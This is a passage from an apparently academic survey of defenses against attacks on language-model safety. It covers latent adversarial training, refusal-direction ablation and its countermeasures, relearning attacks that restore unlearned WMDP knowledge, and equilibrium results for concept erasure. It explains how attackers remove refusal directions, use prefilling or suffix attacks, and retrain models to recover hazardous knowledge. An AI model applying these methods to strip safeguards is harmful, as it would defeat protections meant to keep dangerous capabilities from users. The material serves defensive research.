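Merzouk and colleagues left harmful requests out of the training data and instead used 66 statements from personality questionnaires, all describing undesirable traits, such as "I insult people". The inner attacker perturbs the model's activations to make it agree with a statement, and training teaches it to disagree anyway. They hope the model's resistance to adopting a bad character carries over to harmful requests.

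Training on the statements takes much less data and computing time than standard LAT. It needed no benign data and finished within minutes on one GPU, while standard LAT used 4,947 harmful prompts and 165,297 benign ones in Merzouk and colleagues' comparison. On Qwen3-8B, 30 steps of training on the statements lowered the success of direct requests and five types of jailbreak to nearly zero, without clearly lowering scores on general tests. Merzouk and colleagues stopped standard LAT when the model's general abilities began to suffer, and the resulting model was less robust. On Llama-3-8B, standard LAT remained slightly better against some attacks.

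The two methods differed most on 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. The original Qwen model refused 53% of them, the personality-trained model 66%, and the model with standard LAT 99%. A defender can therefore get a low attack success rate by making the model refuse nearly everything near a dangerous subject, as in the example with the large bound. Le and colleagues had tested an earlier version of personality training, with a different mix of statements, on the same prompts. That model refused 97.3%, only slightly less than the 99.6% for standard LAT, so the 66% rate may depend on the details of the training.

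It is also unclear how much the personality content matters. Merzouk and colleagues tried reversing the desired answers, shuffling them, and using statements about unrelated traits such as artistic interests. All of these eventually lowered attack success too, but with severe losses in general ability. The right statements evidently make the defense less damaging to general ability, but some of the protection seems to come from training a model to hold a fixed answer under perturbation, whatever that answer is.

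Results on Mistral-7B, a model with much weaker safety training, were more mixed. After eight training steps, the success rate of suffix searches fell from 78% to 3%, but direct requests still succeeded 33% of the time and rewriting attacks 25%. Merzouk and colleagues describe this as an average reduction of 82% across six attacks, but an adversary can choose the most effective attack, which here was a direct request.

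### Tests designed against the defense

LAT's inner attacker adapts throughout training, but once training ends, an adversary can adapt to the model and the defense can no longer respond. Most published tests use only existing text attacks. Some of these attacks adapt to the model they target. Merzouk and colleagues, for example, ran two gradient-based searches directly on the defended model. But those searches were not designed specifically for LAT, and they call their evaluation "only partially adaptive" because it includes no attack aimed at the questionnaire format used in training.

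LAT also made other existing attacks less successful in outside tests. *MixAT* (2025), which presents a competing defense, tested a publicly released Llama-3-8B model trained with LAT against two further types of text attack. Compared with the original model, the success rate fell from 12.5% to 2.5% for one attack and from 94% to zero for the other. These results make it less likely that LAT protects only against the attacks its developers chose, but both attacks were fixed methods that were not adapted to LAT.

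Two findings suggest that a designed attack would do better. When Nasr and colleagues compared attacks on published defenses, human testers succeeded in every scenario in which a fixed set of attack prompts had failed completely. Sheshadri and colleagues found it relatively difficult to break their own Llama-3 model by hand, but they did find prompts that worked.

The inner problem covers only perturbations within the bound, at the chosen layers, that lead to the kinds of harmful answer in the training data. An attacker might therefore look outside these limits. For example, a low training loss is little evidence that the model will resist a prompt that moves the activations further than $\epsilon$. LAT can also change how a model encodes refusal, so an attacker who has the weights can study the new encoding before choosing an attack.

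*Latent Fusion Jailbreak* (2025) comes closer to a full round of attack and defense. It presents an attack that blends the activations of harmful and harmless prompts, and a form of LAT meant to stop it. For every test prompt, the researchers recomputed the attack on the defended model, including which layers and tokens to change. The attack succeeded 94.1% of the time on average against five undefended models, and 85.6% after training on benign data alone. Training with the adversarial loss made the models more resistant. However, this training used the same kind of attack as the test, and the researchers did not test other adaptive attacks on activations or measure whether the defended models were still useful.

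## Refusal after latent adversarial training, where redundancy can help the defender

Extra copies of the refusal signal could help the defender, but early evidence suggested that chat models had few useful ones. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed a refusal direction as the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. When they removed this direction throughout the network, the models largely stopped refusing a set of 100 harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. The removal is the same mean projection as before, but used here by the adversary.

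### One direction or several

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later looked for groups of perpendicular directions that control refusal both separately and in combination. They found groups of up to five directions in every model they tested.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions with missing information and of tasks the model can't do. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet amplifying any of the eleven had much the same effect, making the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals.

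Joad and colleagues also found that removing the direction for any one kind of refusal from Gemma-2-9B stopped at most 14.1% of refusals in a mixed test. Removing a single direction computed from all eleven kinds together stopped 81.1%. The same comparison gave 39.1% and 69.5% on Llama-3-8B, and 73.5% and 87.1% on an older Qwen model. Having eleven distinct directions therefore gave little protection against an attacker who averaged over all of them. Similarly, one well-chosen deletion removed gender from word vectors that seemed to store it in dozens of directions.

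Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, call such models fail-open because losing one part of the refusal mechanism is enough to make them comply. They also found that six types of jailbreak prompt weakened the refusal direction, by as much as 83%. An attacker limited to prompts may therefore be weakening the same direction that an attacker with the weights suppresses directly.

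### Latent adversarial training on Llama-2-7B

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) expected LAT to spread refusal over more directions. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, they compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with two further-trained versions, one with embedding-space training and the other with untargeted LAT at the fourth layer.

The researchers recorded each model's activations on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and took the difference within each pair. They then used singular value decomposition to split the differences into perpendicular components, ordered by how much of the variation each explains. They also removed refusal directions and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the models still refused.

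| Model | First component | Second component | Refusals, original model's direction removed | Refusals, embedding-trained model's direction removed | Refusals, LAT model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 5% | 20.4% | not reported | 10.8% |
| Embedding-space training | 44% | 5% | 24.0% | 38.1% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 25.8% | not reported | 16.9% |

LAT had concentrated the differences, with two components explaining about 74%. Abbas and colleagues conclude that this made the model more vulnerable to the removal of its own direction. The comparison with the embedding-trained model supports this conclusion (16.9% for LAT against 38.1%). The comparison with the original model doesn't, because the 95% intervals for LAT (13.7% to 20.1%) and the original (16.9% to 23.9%) overlap, and the difference of 3.5 points is only about 1.4 standard errors.

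An adaptive adversary can also use a direction taken from another model. The LAT model's direction lowered refusals the most in all three models, so the last column is the relevant one for an attacker who has all of these directions. In that column the order of the models reverses, and the LAT model refused most often. Its lead of 6.2 points over the original is nearly three standard errors. The embedding-trained model's 38.1% reflects the attacker's poor choice of direction more than any redundancy in the model, since a better direction brought refusals down to 13.7%.

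On this evidence, LAT helped a little, but it also produced the most effective direction for attacking the other models. All three models lost most of their refusals. The study covers one base model, with one trained version per method.

### Why explained variance is an imperfect measure of redundancy

A signal can be redundant even when the first component explains a large share of the variation. Suppose a model refuses whenever either of two numbers is above 0.4, and both are 0 for harmless prompts. If every harmful prompt sets both numbers to 1, the model stores the signal twice. But the first component explains all of the variation, and removing the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts returns both numbers to 0, just as LEACE removed sixteen copies of a label in one step.

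Suppose instead that half of the harmful prompts set only the first number to 1, and the other half set only the second. Each prompt's signal is then in one number, and the first component explains only half of the variation. Removing the average difference leaves 0.5 in the number that marks each prompt, so the model still refuses every time. The first component's share of the variation correctly predicts which model still refuses after this attack, but that model has no backup copies of the signal.

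The differences between prompts also include much that is unrelated to refusal. For example, Abbas and colleagues used a harmful instruction to write a script that exploits software vulnerabilities and a harmless one to give three health tips. These differ in topic and form regardless of whether the model refuses either. LAT's second component could reflect such differences, and the first component's share would rise if training only reduced variation unrelated to refusal.

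*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) gives evidence that the share still helps predict the effect of single-direction attacks. Labunets trained copies of a 1-billion-parameter language model to refuse 40 chemistry questions, varying the number of different first words in the refusals from 1 to 16. More varied first words gave a higher stable rank, which is 1 divided by the first component's share, and the model then lost fewer refusals when Labunets removed one direction. Labunets didn't test removing several directions, which would show whether the variety had created backups.

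In Llama-2-7B, the shares correspond to stable ranks of about 1.9 after LAT, 2.0 originally and 2.3 after embedding-space training. The three models fall in the same order when ranked by refusal after each model's own direction is removed, but this would happen by chance one time in six.

### Self-repair

A more direct test of redundancy is to remove part of a network and see whether another part takes over. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) found that when one attention layer was removed from a language model, a later layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might be expected to encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the effect across several models and on ordinary text, but the compensation was imperfect and noisy.

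A component can look like a backup when it has only stopped subtracting from the correct answer. Suppose one component adds 10 points to the correct answer, and a later one always subtracts a fifth of whatever the first adds. Removing the first component also removes the 2-point subtraction, so the answer loses only 8 points, just as it would if a backup had supplied 2.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally works this way. They weakened a signal by degrees in four language models that were judging statements true or false. A backup that switches on would do nothing until the signal became weak enough. Instead, the contribution of most later components changed along a straight line:

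$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the original signal, $a$ is what the component contributes without it, and $\gamma$ is fixed. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights, with a negative $\gamma$. If refusal behaves similarly, some apparent self-repair is a limited rebound and not a second mechanism that could replace the first. But Ahmad and colleagues didn't study refusal.

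Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found signs of real backups. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once, to look for features whose removal makes a model comply. In Llama-3.1-8B they found 110, but 77 of them were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter. When the researchers left the inactive features in place and removed only the others, the number of harmful requests that the model answered fell from about 600 of 861 to 372. In Gemma-2-2B it fell from about 280 to 103. These drops imply that some features became active only after others were removed.

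It is less clear that these features hold a second copy of refusal. Many appeared to concern punctuation or programming. Amplifying them made Gemma refuse harmless questions, for example by calling meditation illegal, but Llama only repeated the word "no". Removing both groups together defeated refusal in most of Llama's cases, so any backup didn't stop an attacker who looked for it.

### Training refusal to survive removal

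Ordinary training doesn't encourage a model to develop backup mechanisms for refusal, so several defenses remove the refusal direction during training and reward the model for refusing without it. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) introduced this idea. The Llama-3-8B model it trained this way still complied with harmful requests after some adversarial suffix searches, often when the resulting prompts differed greatly from the ordinary instructions used to compute the direction.

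Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, instead trained models on extended refusals to spread the refusal signal over many tokens. Removing the refusal direction lowered refusal rates by 70 to 80 percentage points in the original models, but the defended models still refused more than 90% of the time. MMLU scores fell by 0.5 to 1.3 points. The defended models also became less coherent after the removal, which suggests that refusal had become entangled with their general abilities. This could help the defender, because the attacker ends up with a worse model.

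*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepRefusal, which removes the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens during training. It reduced the success of six types of attack by about 95%. But it uses a single direction computed before training, because recomputing the direction during training proved unstable. Training therefore never removes the new direction that the model develops in response.

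Coalson and Hong addressed this with ten rounds of training that effectively use INLP for defense. Each round finds a direction that currently controls refusal, removes it along with all earlier ones, and trains the model to refuse without them. It leaves activations on harmless prompts intact and trains the model to answer those prompts as before.

They compared the result on Llama-3-8B with a variant that removes only the newest direction in each round. In both versions, adding any one of five directions could noticeably increase refusals of harmless requests. But when they removed all ten directions found in training, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 0% to 1% in the full version and from 0% to 97% in the variant. So directions that can each trigger refusal aren't necessarily backups for one another, and only joint removal revealed this difference between the two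 versions.

The gains also leveled off after the seventh round, by which point the average success rate of four types of text attack on Gemma-2-2B had fallen from 54.8% to 1.2%. This looks like convergence, though only for those four types.

Coalson and Hong then attacked the finished models by removing either the average difference or a direction found by optimization. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the models answered under whichever removal worked better.

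| Model | Original | Embedding-space training | Targeted LAT | DeepRefusal | Ten-round training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 66.5 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 93.0 | 13.5 | 51.5 | 37.5 | 17.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 93.0 | 1.0 | 56.5 | 22.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.0 | 25.0 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 0.0 |

Targeted LAT protected Llama-2-7B much better here than untargeted LAT had in the experiments by Abbas and colleagues, but it left Llama-3-8B and the smaller Gemma vulnerable. Embedding-space training, which isn't designed to spread refusal, did about as well as the ten rounds on three of the four models, but it also made models refuse harmless requests. After this training, Llama-3-8B answered only 18% of harmless prompts that look harmful, compared with 92% after the ten rounds. The ten-round model had an advantage in this test because its training included other prompts from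 the same collection.

The 17.0% for the ten-round Llama-3-8B matters more than the 1% from the earlier test. Removing all ten directions known to the defender had almost no effect, but a single new direction optimized by the attacker had a much larger effect. The same model was also vulnerable to prefilling attacks, under which it answered 83.5% to 87.5% of harmful requests.

Other defenders try to hide the refusal direction from the attacker. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) replaces the activations that trigger refusal with random substitutes and adjusts later parts of the network to read them. After an attack, refusal scores were 2.16 points higher than without the defense on Llama-3-8B and 14.70 points higher on Gemma-2-9B, but Gemma also lost more of its usefulness. Another method adds a decoy signal so that the attacker removes the decoy and leaves refusal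 intact. According to *Fool's Gold* (2026), attack success returned to 65% once the attacker re-estimated the direction to account for the decoy.

In *INSEP* (November 2026), Brugere, Jiang and colleagues presented a defense of the same name that trains a model so that its activations on harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the refusal direction. The model must keep refusing the harmful prompts, so refusal has to depend on something other than the average difference between the two sets of activations. Brugere and colleagues also note that adaptive attacks that obfuscate activations have defeated detectors that read them.

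They compared seven defenses on eight models under five attacks, with a score that rewards low harm, coherent and direct answers, few refusals of harmless requests and retained knowledge. INSEP averaged 0.80, LAT 0.52 and the undefended models 0.47. On Qwen2.5-7B, the most effective attack was an automated search for the best way to remove refusal. It produced a harm score of 0.17 against INSEP, 0.86 against LAT and 0.85 with no defense. LAT reached almost zero harm on Llama-3.2-1B, but that model refused 86% of harmless test prompts.

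INSEP leads partly because it was the only defense in the comparison trained against prefilling, one of the five attacks. Most of the attacks also estimated their direction from prompts that largely overlapped with INSEP's training data, although INSEP held up in a separate test with new prompts. Brugere and colleagues didn't test removing a new direction optimized on the defended model, the kind of removal that worked best against the ten-round Llama-3-8B.

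## Unlearned knowledge and the adversary who retrains the model

A model that refuses a request may still be able to answer it, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can get the answer. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. Developers train a finished model further until it can no longer answer questions on a forbidden subject, while trying to preserve its other abilities. The adversary has the weights and can retrain the model. Erasers such as LEACE offer little protection against this adversary because they edit activations rather than the weights, and the adversary can run the network without the edit.

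### Pushing activations towards a random vector

Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) in 2024. The developer collects a forget set of texts on the forbidden subject and a retain set of ordinary texts, then picks a layer and a random vector $u$. If $h(t)$ is the activation for token $t$ at that layer and $h_0(t)$ is its value in the original model, training minimizes

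$$\sum_{t \in \text{forget}} \|h(t) - c\,u\|^2 \;+\; \alpha \sum_{t \in \text{retain}} \|h(t) - h_0(t)\|^2 .$$

The first term pulls the activations of every forbidden token towards the same point, $c\,u$, where $c$ is a fixed number. The second keeps the activations of ordinary text where they were. Later layers then receive much the same meaningless vector whatever the forbidden question was, so the model's answers are no better than guesses.

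This loss does not require any change to the weights that store the facts. A network can satisfy it by recognizing the subject and overwriting the activations. If a model had a table of 1,000 facts and a switch that replaced the answers with noise, retraining on ten of the facts could turn off the switch and bring back the other 990 as well. If the developer had emptied the table instead, the same retraining would restore only those ten.

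Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that linear probes recover little of the unlearned knowledge from the activations of RMU models, although jailbreak prompts still extract it. Training a new probe, the standard test of concept erasure, can therefore miss knowledge that remains in the weights.

### Relearning from two examples

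In 2024, Sheshadri and colleagues measured how easily retraining reverses unlearning in Zephyr-7B, a 2023 model. They used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which tests knowledge related to dangerous subjects with four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing scores 25%. Before unlearning, the model scored 62.5% on biology and 43.2% on cybersecurity.

They unlearned both subjects with RMU and, in separate runs, with gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the forbidden text badly. They also tried each method with LAT, in which an inner attacker perturbed activations to bring the forbidden text back. They then trained each finished model repeatedly on a single batch of two texts from the forget set.

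Scores rose by 15.7 points on average. Relearning closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model when LAT was not used and 59.9% when it was. The table gives the RMU results in percent, with standard errors over three runs. The original model scored 39.5% on AGIEval, a test of general ability.

| Method | AGIEval | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity after relearning | Biology after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
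| RMU | 35.8 ± 0.2 | 28.4 ± 0.8 | 35.0 ± 1.2 | 50.3 ± 5.8 |
| RMU with LAT | 33.7 ± 0.6 | 24.4 ± 0.8 | 31.0 ± 2.0 | 43.0 ± 7.4 |

The attacker reached lower scores against models with LAT, but LAT didn't clearly slow relearning. On cybersecurity, retraining on two texts raised the score by 6.6 points with or without LAT. The share of the gap that relearning closed fell from 45% to 35% only because the model with LAT started four points lower. With gradient ascent on biology, the score rose slightly more with LAT (28.5 points against 25.6). The two RMU models differed by 7.3 points on biology, which is less than the standard error of about 9 points.

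Some of the recovery may not be regained knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. A model could therefore improve a great deal by regaining only its ability to spot such patterns.

### Restoring knowledge or teaching it anew

Two texts can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so any knowledge that came back after retraining on them was probably still in the model. An attacker who retrains on more data may instead be teaching the model the subject again. That would work on any model, so it wouldn't show whether the unlearning failed.

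Deeb and Roger separate the two by choosing facts that don't help anyone guess the others. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975, for example, doesn't help date the release of *Pac-Man*. They unlearned all the facts, retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others.

They applied this test to Llama 3 8B after unlearning by RMU, by a version of gradient ascent, and by training on wrong answers. For facts learned in its original training, the retrained model scored at least 88% as high on the held-out questions as the original model did after the same retraining. This ratio somewhat overstates the recovery because it includes correct guesses. If the original scored 60%, random guessing would already give a ratio of 42%, and a ratio of 88% would mean that about 79% of the original's advantage over guessing had returned.

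As a control, Deeb and Roger used a model that had never learned the facts. They invented names and birth years, retrained an ordinary model on some of them, and tested it on the rest. Its best score was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing, so the retraining itself taught it almost nothing about the held-out birth years.

They also checked that the test detects facts they knew were still in the model. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide some of the birthdays. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining the model on other birthdays brought it back to 83%.

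Unlearning looked more successful on birthdays that the researchers had recently taught the whole model. The recovery ratio was below 35% after two of the three methods, but it stayed high after RMU. Tests that first teach a model invented facts may therefore overstate how robust unlearning is for knowledge from the original training.

### Dominant and minor directions

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (May 2026) offered an explanation for such fast recovery in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activations on a forget set and split them into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations varied along each. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones shared the rest.

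Unlearning moved the activations mainly along the dominant directions. Relearning then often reversed more than 90% of that movement, but much less of the movement along minor directions. In a simplified model of training, the share recovered along a direction with variance $\sigma^2$ after $T$ steps is

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma^2 T},$$

where $c$ is a constant. Suppose a dominant direction has 100 times the variance of a minor one. By the time relearning has undone 95% of the change along the first, it has undone only 3% along the second.

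According to this formula alone, an attacker could recover the minor directions by training 100 times longer. Xiao and colleagues argue that this wouldn't work either, because dominant directions carry what the texts have in common, such as their topic, while minor ones carry details specific to each text, so training on some texts does little to recover the minor directions of others. The derivation assumes that the network is nearly linear around its original weights. It also describes only the return of the old activations, but an attacker just needs correct answers and might get them with different activations.

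Their defense, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant part of each activation before computing the unlearning loss:

$$P_\perp h = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (v_k \cdot h)\,v_k .$$

Here $v_0$ is the direction of the average activation, and the other $v_k$ are the most dominant directions. Training can then reduce the loss mostly by changing the minor directions. The researchers removed 32 directions for cybersecurity and 8 for biology.

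They added MCU to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of the network's feedforward layers to be perpendicular to their original values. They also combined MCU with two existing methods. Collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), which Sondej and Yang introduced in 2025, removes dominant directions from the weight updates. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) searches for weights at which small changes have little effect.

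The ordinary relearning test follows Deeb and Roger. The attacker retrains the model on 80% of a filtered set of WMDP facts, and the researchers test it on the other 20%. The table shows held-out accuracy before and after relearning. The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity, 64.0% on biology and 65.1% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

| Method | MMLU after unlearning cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | Biology |
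|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% |
| RMU, MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% → 53.9% | 28.0% → 48.7% |
| RMU, CIR | 64.1% | 28.0% → 50.5% | 27.9% → 47.6% |
| RMU, CIR, MCU | 64.7% | 31.7% → 43.3% | 32.2% → 39.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR, SAM | 65.3% | 26.2% → 28.5% | 25.9% → 31.4% |
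| MLP Breaking, CIR, MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% |

MCU on its own barely helped RMU, which lost almost all its effect on cybersecurity. The best results also required MLP Breaking and CIR, and CIR accounts for most of the improvement over MLP Breaking alone. SAM did better than MCU on cybersecurity, although Xiao and colleagues describe SAM's benefits as limited.

Some of MCU's apparent advantage over CIR comes from different starting scores, because a model that starts below chance has further to rise. The researchers therefore also compared versions that started within half a point of each other. MCU lowered the score after relearning from 38.9% to 32.6% on cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% on biology. These tests are small, with about 41 held-out questions on cybersecurity and 29 on biology, so a single biology question can be worth more than three points.

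Removing the same number of other directions gives better evidence for the account of dominant directions. With MLP Breaking and CIR, the cybersecurity score after relearning was 31.6% when the most dominant directions were removed, 36.9% when moderately dominant ones were, and 37.6% when random ones were. MCU also helped on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, but relearning still raised that model's cybersecurity score from 29.0% to 36.4%.

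### An adversary who targets the representations

Xiao and colleagues then tested an attacker who knows that the defense works on activations. They assumed this attacker has the unlearned model, the original model from before unlearning, and the same 80% of the forget set. The attacker retrains the unlearned model so that its activations on those texts match the original model's.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology |
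|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.2% → 58.6% | 35.1% → 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR | 19.1% → 35.8% | 20.5% → 31.8% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR, MCU | 25.8% → 28.7% | 23.9% → 28.0% |

Gradient ascent failed completely, while MCU held the rise to about three or four points. But an attacker who already has the original model has no reason to repair the unlearned one, so this tests what the weights contain more than it tests a realistic threat. Despite the attacker's extra access, the attack also recovered less cybersecurity knowledge from the MCU model than ordinary retraining had (28.7% against 31.6%), so an adversary free to choose would have used retraining there.

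It is also unclear whether MCU removes facts or hides each one separately. Deeb and Roger warn that their test can miss knowledge if a method hides each fact in a separate part of the model, because retraining on some facts wouldn't uncover the others. If minor directions carry details specific to each text, MCU may come close to doing this. The attacker could then score low on held-out facts that the model still contains.

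### Distilling into new weights

Researchers can also look for leftover knowledge by comparing an unlearned model with an oracle, a model never trained on the forbidden material. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) use the term "true forgetting" only for equivalence to such a model. None of the families of unlearning methods they survey achieves it.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show that matching an oracle's behavior isn't enough to prevent fast relearning. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and an oracle on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it.

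A new network with random weights, trained to copy the same oracle, learned Korean at about the oracle's speed. Its outputs also matched the oracle's, but its weights had never held any Korean. The results were the same when the researchers kept addition and subtraction and tried to remove multiplication and division.

Developers of large models usually don't have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. They trained a new network to imitate its outputs (distillation), and this student relearned considerably more slowly than the teacher. The result depends on how well the teacher has unlearned. In arithmetic, the RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of the forbidden problems and only 62% of the permitted ones, and its student resisted relearning less well than the students of better teachers.

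Training a new network is expensive. A cheaper version, UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned weights $\theta$:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. More damage gave better protection but took more training to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computation.

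Those results come from language and arithmetic tasks built for the experiment. On WMDP, with Gemma-2-2B, UNDO slowed relearning compared with unlearning alone, but MMLU scores were 4.88% lower, and other robust methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled too briefly, since they used only 0.015% as much data as was used to train the model originally.

### Filtering the training data

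A developer who controls the original training can leave the forbidden material out of the data. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the total. Scores on general tests did not fall.

The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text related to the removed subject. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times as much retraining as earlier defenses added after training could withstand. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which, like MLP Breaking, pushes activations on forbidden text to be perpendicular to the original activations.

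Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, with or without LAT, but didn't raise the filtered models' scores. The articles had nothing to do with the forbidden biology, so the retraining can only have restored knowledge that circuit breaking had left in the weights.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) directly compared data filtering with RMU, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered either whole documents or individual tokens. To filter tokens, they either let the model read medical words without learning to predict them or replaced the words with a placeholder. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to retrain each model to match an unfiltered one.

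This attack teaches medicine anew, so the filtered models show roughly how much text that takes. At 1.8 billion parameters, the attacker needed 1.5 times as much text after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as much when the model could read medical words but not learn to predict them, and 13 times as much when those words were replaced. RMU also lost robustness faster than filtering as models grew. But Rathi and Radford didn't test newer unlearning methods such as CIR, and the advantage of document filtering was small, perhaps because documents on other subjects still contain some medicine.

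Filtered models could still recognize medical text. Linear probes distinguished medical tokens from others almost as well in these models as in an unfiltered one. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions, the one trained with placeholders refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests.

Filtering the training data does not stop a model from using facts that an attacker supplies in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer. Models defended only by filtering did well, while models with circuit breaking largely failed to use the passage, whether or not their data had also been filtered. When the attacker both retrained the model and supplied the passage, every defense they tested failed.

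## What has been proved about whether the rounds end

A proof can rule out attacks that nobody has tried yet. To show that the rounds end, it must establish that the contest has an equilibrium, a pair of moves from which neither the defender nor the adversary gains by changing only their own move. It must also establish that the two sides reach this equilibrium by taking turns, because alternating moves may cycle around it forever.

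### An equilibrium against linear adversaries

In their 2022 paper on linear adversarial erasure, Ravfogel and colleagues wrote the contest as a game over a single loss. The adversary chooses weights $\theta$ to predict each label $z_n$ from its vector $x_n$. The defender chooses an orthogonal projection $P$ that deletes $k$ directions:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}_k}\;\sum_n \ell\big(z_n,\ \theta^{\top}Px_n\big).$$

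The limit $k$ stops the defender from winning by deleting everything. The paper recommends the smallest $k$ that still does the most harm to the adversary.

The equal-means theorem in *LEACE*, published a year later, gives a short proof that this game has an equilibrium. The proof assumes a concept with two values, a convex loss and an adversary who may add a constant to the score. If the defender deletes the direction between the two group averages, no choice of weights beats the best constant guess. If the adversary sets every weight to zero and makes that guess, the loss is the same whatever the defender deletes. Neither side can do better by changing only its own move, so one deletion is enough. Ravfogel and colleagues had already given the same argument for linear regression, where the loss at equilibrium is the variance of the label, the error of always predicting its average.

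They had no formula for classification in 2022, so they searched for the projection by gradient steps. This search is difficult because the set of projections has gaps. In two dimensions, for example, the average of "keep only the first number" and "keep only the second" halves every vector, which isn't a projection. Their method, R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure), allows all such averages during the search. For vectors of $D$ numbers, these are the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to $D-k$, a set called the Fantope. When the search ends, R-LACE keeps the $D-k$ directions with the largest eigenvalues and deletes the rest.

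In the relaxed game, the loss for a fixed predictor is convex in $P$. The defender is maximizing, so the standard theorems that guarantee an equilibrium in convex–concave games need the loss to be concave in $P$, and the paper isn't quite right to describe the game as convex–concave. An equilibrium still exists, by the argument above. A true projection is also still a best response for the defender after the relaxation, because a convex function reaches its maximum at a corner of the allowed set and the corners of the Fantope are the true projections. But gradient steps can get stuck at a corner that is only a local maximum.

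INLP's rounds solve the version of this game in which the adversary looks for the unit direction along which the vectors have the largest squared covariance with the label, without correcting for correlations between coordinates. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that deleting these directions one at a time, starting with the best, is optimal for the defender for every number $k$ of deleted directions.

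### How much can remain after perfect erasure

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) deals with adversaries of every kind. The defender computes an erased vector $R$ from $X$ and wants it to be independent of the concept $Z$. A constant $R$ would do, so an equilibrium in which the adversary learns nothing always exists. What matters is how much else survives. The paper proves that

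$$I(R;X)\;\le\;H(X\mid Z),$$

the same ceiling that the encoder and decoder of Simai and colleagues reach under their assumptions. Going above the ceiling has a price. A defender who wants to retain $u$ bits must leak at least $u - H(X\mid Z)$ bits about the concept.

Suppose there are only four possible vectors, all equally likely. Women have $x_1$ or $x_2$, and men have $x_3$ or $x_4$. The defender replaces $x_1$ and $x_3$ with $r_1$, and $x_2$ and $x_4$ with $r_2$. This reduces the information in the vector from two bits to one, which is the most it can carry while revealing nothing about gender.

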